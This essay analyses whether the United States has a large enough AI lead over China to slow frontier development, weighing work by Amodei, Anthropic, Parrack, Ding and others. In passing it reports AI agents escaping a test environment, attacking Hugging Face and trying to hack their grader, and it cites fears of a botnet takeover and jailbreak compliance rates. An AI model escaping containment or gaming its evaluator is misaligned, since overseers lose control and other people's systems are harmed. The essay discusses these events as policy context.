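The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, although many people expect copying to get easier as information spreads. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, partly because its civilian industries already had most of the necessary skills. China has had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with espionage.

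Their explanation is complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts and lines of software that a small error can spoil the performance of the whole aircraft. Much of what its builders know comes from years of testing and is hard to write down. A rival that steals the plans still lacks that experience, and it needs laboratories, suppliers and skilled workers to use the plans.

The argument fits chipmaking well. Huawei and SMIC know what Nvidia and TSMC have achieved but still can't make comparable chips in comparable numbers. It fits AI models less well. DeepSeek needed about four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. A follower can learn from a model by asking it questions, but can't learn to build a jet engine by watching it fly. A copy of a model's weights is also ready to use, unlike a set of plans.

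But models may become more like fighters. If more of each new advance comes from training environments, the systems that run them and experience with failed experiments, k will fall even if Chinese developers can still query American models.

### From imitation to innovation

A follower that gets close to the frontier also needs different strengths. In *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti describe an economy that can adopt the world's best technology or improve its own. In simplified form, its next level of productivity is

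η × frontier level + γ × own level,

where η measures how well it adopts technology and γ how well it innovates. Dividing by its present level shows how much each source contributes to growth. An economy at half the frontier level gets 2η from adoption, while one at 90 percent gets only 1.1η. Innovation contributes γ in both cases, so it matters relatively more as the economy catches up.

Adopting existing technology often rewards large investments by established companies and experienced managers, while innovation depends more on finding the most talented people and replacing those who perform badly. Acemoglu and his colleagues warn that established companies can use their money and influence to keep a country protecting them for too long, so that it stops short of the frontier.

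The model concerns whole economies, but Chinese AI doesn't look stuck in this way, since DeepSeek and Moonshot overtook much larger companies. Blocking distillation would slow these two at first but make original research more worthwhile to them, so k might fall now and a might rise later.

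## How large a lead would let the United States slow down

A leader's usable lead is the time it could spend going slower before a rival overtakes it. That time depends partly on how much the leader slows down, how much of its lead it wants to keep, and whether the rival can maintain its speed on its own.

Chinese developers lag by seven months on average, so if they kept to their present speed, American companies could stop for seven months before losing the lead. If American companies instead worked at half speed, their lead would last 14 months, but they would gain only seven extra months for safety work, because at full speed they would have made the same progress in seven. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on following American work and could gain only 4 points a year by themselves.

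| American pace | Lead kept in reserve | Usable lead if China keeps its speed | Usable lead if China depends on following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | None | 7 months | 12 months |
| Full stop | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Half speed | None | 14 months | No limit |
| Half speed | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months |

If the United States stopped completely but wanted to keep part of its lead in reserve, China's dependence on it would help very little, because the United States would have to restart before China slowed down much. Going at half speed would make much better use of that dependence. The figures measure the lag from public releases, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for models that American companies use privately.

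### Amodei's argument

Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace in September 2026. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. There had also been an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His argument can be set out in five steps:

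1. Safety work needs more time, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.
2. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.
3. A Chinese lead would seriously endanger national security.
4. Tighter chip controls, better security and measures against distillation can widen the American lead.
5. The United States should therefore widen its lead and use it to slow down.

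The first two steps currently conflict, because a lead of seven to nine months is too short to provide an extra year or two if China keeps its speed. The fourth step is meant to make up the difference, but it is slow. Amodei believes these measures could widen the lead over three to five years, according to Kumari, but the swarm he fears could arrive in 2027. His most immediate proposal, that every frontier company admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, does not need a wider lead, and Anthropic has committed to it.

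The second step also assumes that Chinese projects would keep their speed without new American models to follow. Anthropic's own policy paper gives reasons to doubt this. If Chinese projects would slow down too, Amodei's limit is too strict. A cautious government might still plan within that limit, because no one knows how fast those projects would move on their own.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the third step is asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

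### The 2028 scenarios

In May 2026, Anthropic described what a wider lead might look like. In its first scenario for 2028, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. That is about the size of today's lead, so Anthropic is in effect treating the present lead as dangerously small.

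One reason Anthropic gives is that close competition pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also distrusts Chinese safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI tested models using a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

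A lead of 12 months looks achievable, but 24 would be very hard. Anthropic cites a study that found tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Institute for Progress's formula converts that ratio into a lead of about 11 months, but only if China gains nothing from following. A lead of 24 months would take a ratio of about 167 to 1. Anthropic could reply that the formula uses past trends, and that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research.

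In May, Anthropic wanted a US lead mainly so that democracies could set the rules for AI. Amodei's September essay proposes using some of that lead to slow down. These aims conflict, because a country that uses 12 months of a 24-month lead to slow down has only 12 left for everything else.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei moves from voluntary restraint towards legal requirements. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also govern the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to coordinate with China without loosening export controls.

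Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks. If every American company did the same, they would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If the others carry on, the delay mostly sets back Anthropic and hardly changes the national lead.

### Whether the lead is already large enough

Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has a large enough advantage to slow down now. He puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1 and considers it more important than a few months' lead in models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that had used up its lead in models could match its rival's speed with about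 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean limiting research while continuing to deploy AI. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each spent half a unit on research, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

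Slowing down may also set the United States back less than it seems to, because rushing causes delays too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. But Parrack's case depends on security against a hostile state, which the companies don't yet have and are not on track to achieve. He calls the lead functionally illusory if China can steal a model's weights overnight.

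ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion based on China's dependence on American work. It examines two ways to slow down. The first is to limit companies' research resources, such as compute. Halving American research compute would shorten the US lead by about three months, according to the Institute for Progress's formula. The second is to hold finished models back for longer. A six-month delay would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might not shrink at all.

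Delaying the release of models uses up less of the lead than limiting research, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. It would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Limits on research address that danger more directly.

### Why a larger lead may never feel sufficient

Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Washington more willing to slow down. People there worry that China's electricity, talent and data will speed up its progress later, and that China will adopt AI faster even if its models are worse. A larger lead in models would ease none of these worries, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

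Qian thinks most of the worries rest on poor evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian also doubts that enough Chinese researchers would leave the United States to change the result during a slowdown.

Donald Trump's comments fit Qian's account, because he used the American lead as a reason to keep going. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that in September he said the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

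The worry about adoption has some basis, because a country with slightly worse models in many more factories and weapons could gain more from AI than the country with the best model. Parrack's distinction between research and deployment is a better answer to that worry. A government concerned about adoption can deploy existing models faster while it slows the development of new ones. It could also decide in advance how long a lead it needs and how to measure that lead, which would make it harder to keep raising the requirement.

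### Whether speed is worth weaker rules

Abiri criticises a different policy, removing safety rules to get ahead. He argues that it makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow innovation substantially, and going faster without them makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

The gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, which he cites as evidence against a lasting lead, but such percentages are a poor measure of how far ahead a country is. Compute also spreads much less easily than software, so a lead based on chips should last longer than one based on a new training method.

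Abiri is more convincing about how much rules burden companies. He points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and that unclear liability can also discourage companies. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. These are good replies to people who oppose testing or audits because of China. They don't settle the dispute over pacing, because a limit on the pace of development, unlike an emissions standard, is meant to slow companies down.

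Abiri's argument counts against waiting for a larger lead before adopting any rules. If leads are short, the United States may never get the lead it was waiting for, and if they are long, it can adopt the rules now and stay ahead.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose forecasts held up fairly well, responded to Anthropic's scenarios in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and begins with its timelines. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic now expects transformative AI in 2028, and Ding says people in the field have been calling it two years away since 2017.

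Ding's main evidence is how slowly countries put new technologies to use. Anthropic claims that a government could bring a new AI capability into military service in weeks. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China may be especially slow, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Even OpenAI had to reorganise a team of three engineers when AI wrote all their code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up its output.

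If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters little, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls, such as a more independent Chinese chip industry, matter more. On Ding's timescale, the United States therefore seems better able to slow down.

The best reply to Ding is that some uses of AI could matter without spreading through an economy, such as a single agency using one model to break into foreign networks. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month with Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Ding reads the same episode as evidence that many of their systems were already fairly secure, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. His historical evidence is a good guide to AI's effects on factories and armies, but a weaker guide to hacking or to AI that escapes control.

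Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. That finding is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. In the same model, a leader that knows it is further ahead takes more precautions, which supports Anthropic's argument.

### What each side assumes about China

Chinese state newspapers treated Amodei's proposal as an attack. The Global Times called it a "silent AI Cold War" and warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily wrote that the American companies wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The charge is partly true, since Amodei does ask for tighter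 controls on China. But he also asks American companies to slow down, which would be unlikely to hold back an independent rival.

China Daily also claims that American restrictions have failed, citing DeepSeek and Kimi K3. If so, the restrictions can't be much of a threat to China's progress. Most positions in this dispute depend on a view of how much China needs American work, though few people state that view openly.

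| Position | Assumption about China | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Chinese projects keep their speed if Americans slow down | The United States can slow down for longer |
| Anthropic's 2028 scenarios | China relies heavily on American chips and models | Blocking them widens the lead by less |
| ChinaTalk | Following saves China about half of its natural lag | A slowdown costs more of the lead |
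| Abiri | New capabilities spread within months | A lead may be worth more than he allows |
| Trump | American restraint would not restrain China | The United States is taking risks it could avoid |
| China Daily | Restrictions have not stopped China's progress | China loses more from the chip controls than it admits |

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's scenarios are in tension. Anthropic's measures would widen the American lead more if China relies more on American models, but the United States would then have less need of a wider lead to slow down.

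### Whether both countries want the same thing

A race requires rivals with the same goal, and there is little evidence that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. Transformer reports evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents China's priorities. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow". On this account, China accepts being one or two years behind in models while it spends about ten years catching up in chips. The strategy is to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories. The government's AI Plus policy fits that description.

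Beijing's handling of American chips is also consistent with the view that it doesn't expect the next two years to decide everything. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s because China was building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected those years to be decisive would probably have bought as many as it could. But Beijing may also have held back because it worried about relying on an American supplier, or because it knew that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad.

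Some Chinese developers have more ambitious goals than their government. Liang wants DeepSeek to make original breakthroughs, and Moonshot competes directly with the best American models. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Goals can also change quickly. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

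China's leaders seem to want self-reliance and widespread use of AI more than they want to be first to superintelligence, which makes it less likely that Beijing would respond to an American slowdown with an emergency national project. But some Chinese companies want to reach the frontier, and Moonshot and DeepSeek might not slow down voluntarily.

### Whether widening the lead provokes China

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The reaction matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by enmity. Widening the lead therefore raises the level of safety only if it increases enmity by a smaller proportion. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety stays at 0.4.

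So far the restrictions have not stopped the two governments from reaching limited agreements. The new rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on human control of military decisions. But neither side had to give up much for that agreement. Ding expects chip controls to do more damage to a future agreement if it relies on devices inside the chips to verify how countries use them, since Beijing would have to trust American hardware that Washington had used against it.

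A longer lead also makes theft more valuable. Stealing the best American model today would save China about seven months of work, but with the lead Anthropic wants, it would save one or two years. American AI companies would therefore need better security before the United States could safely rely on a longer lead.

### A negotiated slowdown

If both countries slowed down together, the United States would not need a usable lead, but each country could gain a great deal by cheating. Amodei therefore wants any agreement to have strong verification or to be limited enough that a violation would not give one side an existential military advantage. Kumari lists Amodei's options, which range from banning certain dangerous uses and testing models for acute risks to creating a global standards body and limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers a broad limit on AI progress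 much harder to achieve.

The talks of autumn 2026 reached only the easier end of that range. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two leaders set up a dialogue on AI at their Washington summit in September and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

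The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described the agreement as a ban on launching major military operations without human involvement and said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. None of the announced results limits how fast either country develops AI.

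Xi and Trump both say they want to keep AI safe but have shown little interest in slowing it down. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

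The United States also has little to offer China in return for a slower pace as long as it refuses to trade away its export controls. Relaxing them would be the most obvious concession, but it would give Chinese developers more compute and make an American slowdown riskier if the agreement failed. The United States would give up much less by sharing safety tests, though these are probably worth less to China.

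China's dependence on American work makes an agreement less urgent for the United States. If Chinese developers slow down when American ones do, the United States can get part of the benefit of a treaty without China's consent. It could start with a domestic speed limit on recursive self-improvement, as Amodei proposes, and watch whether Chinese progress slows too. This would provide a measurement now missing from the dispute, of how much Chinese progress depends on American work. The United States could lift the limit if Chinese developers did not slow down.
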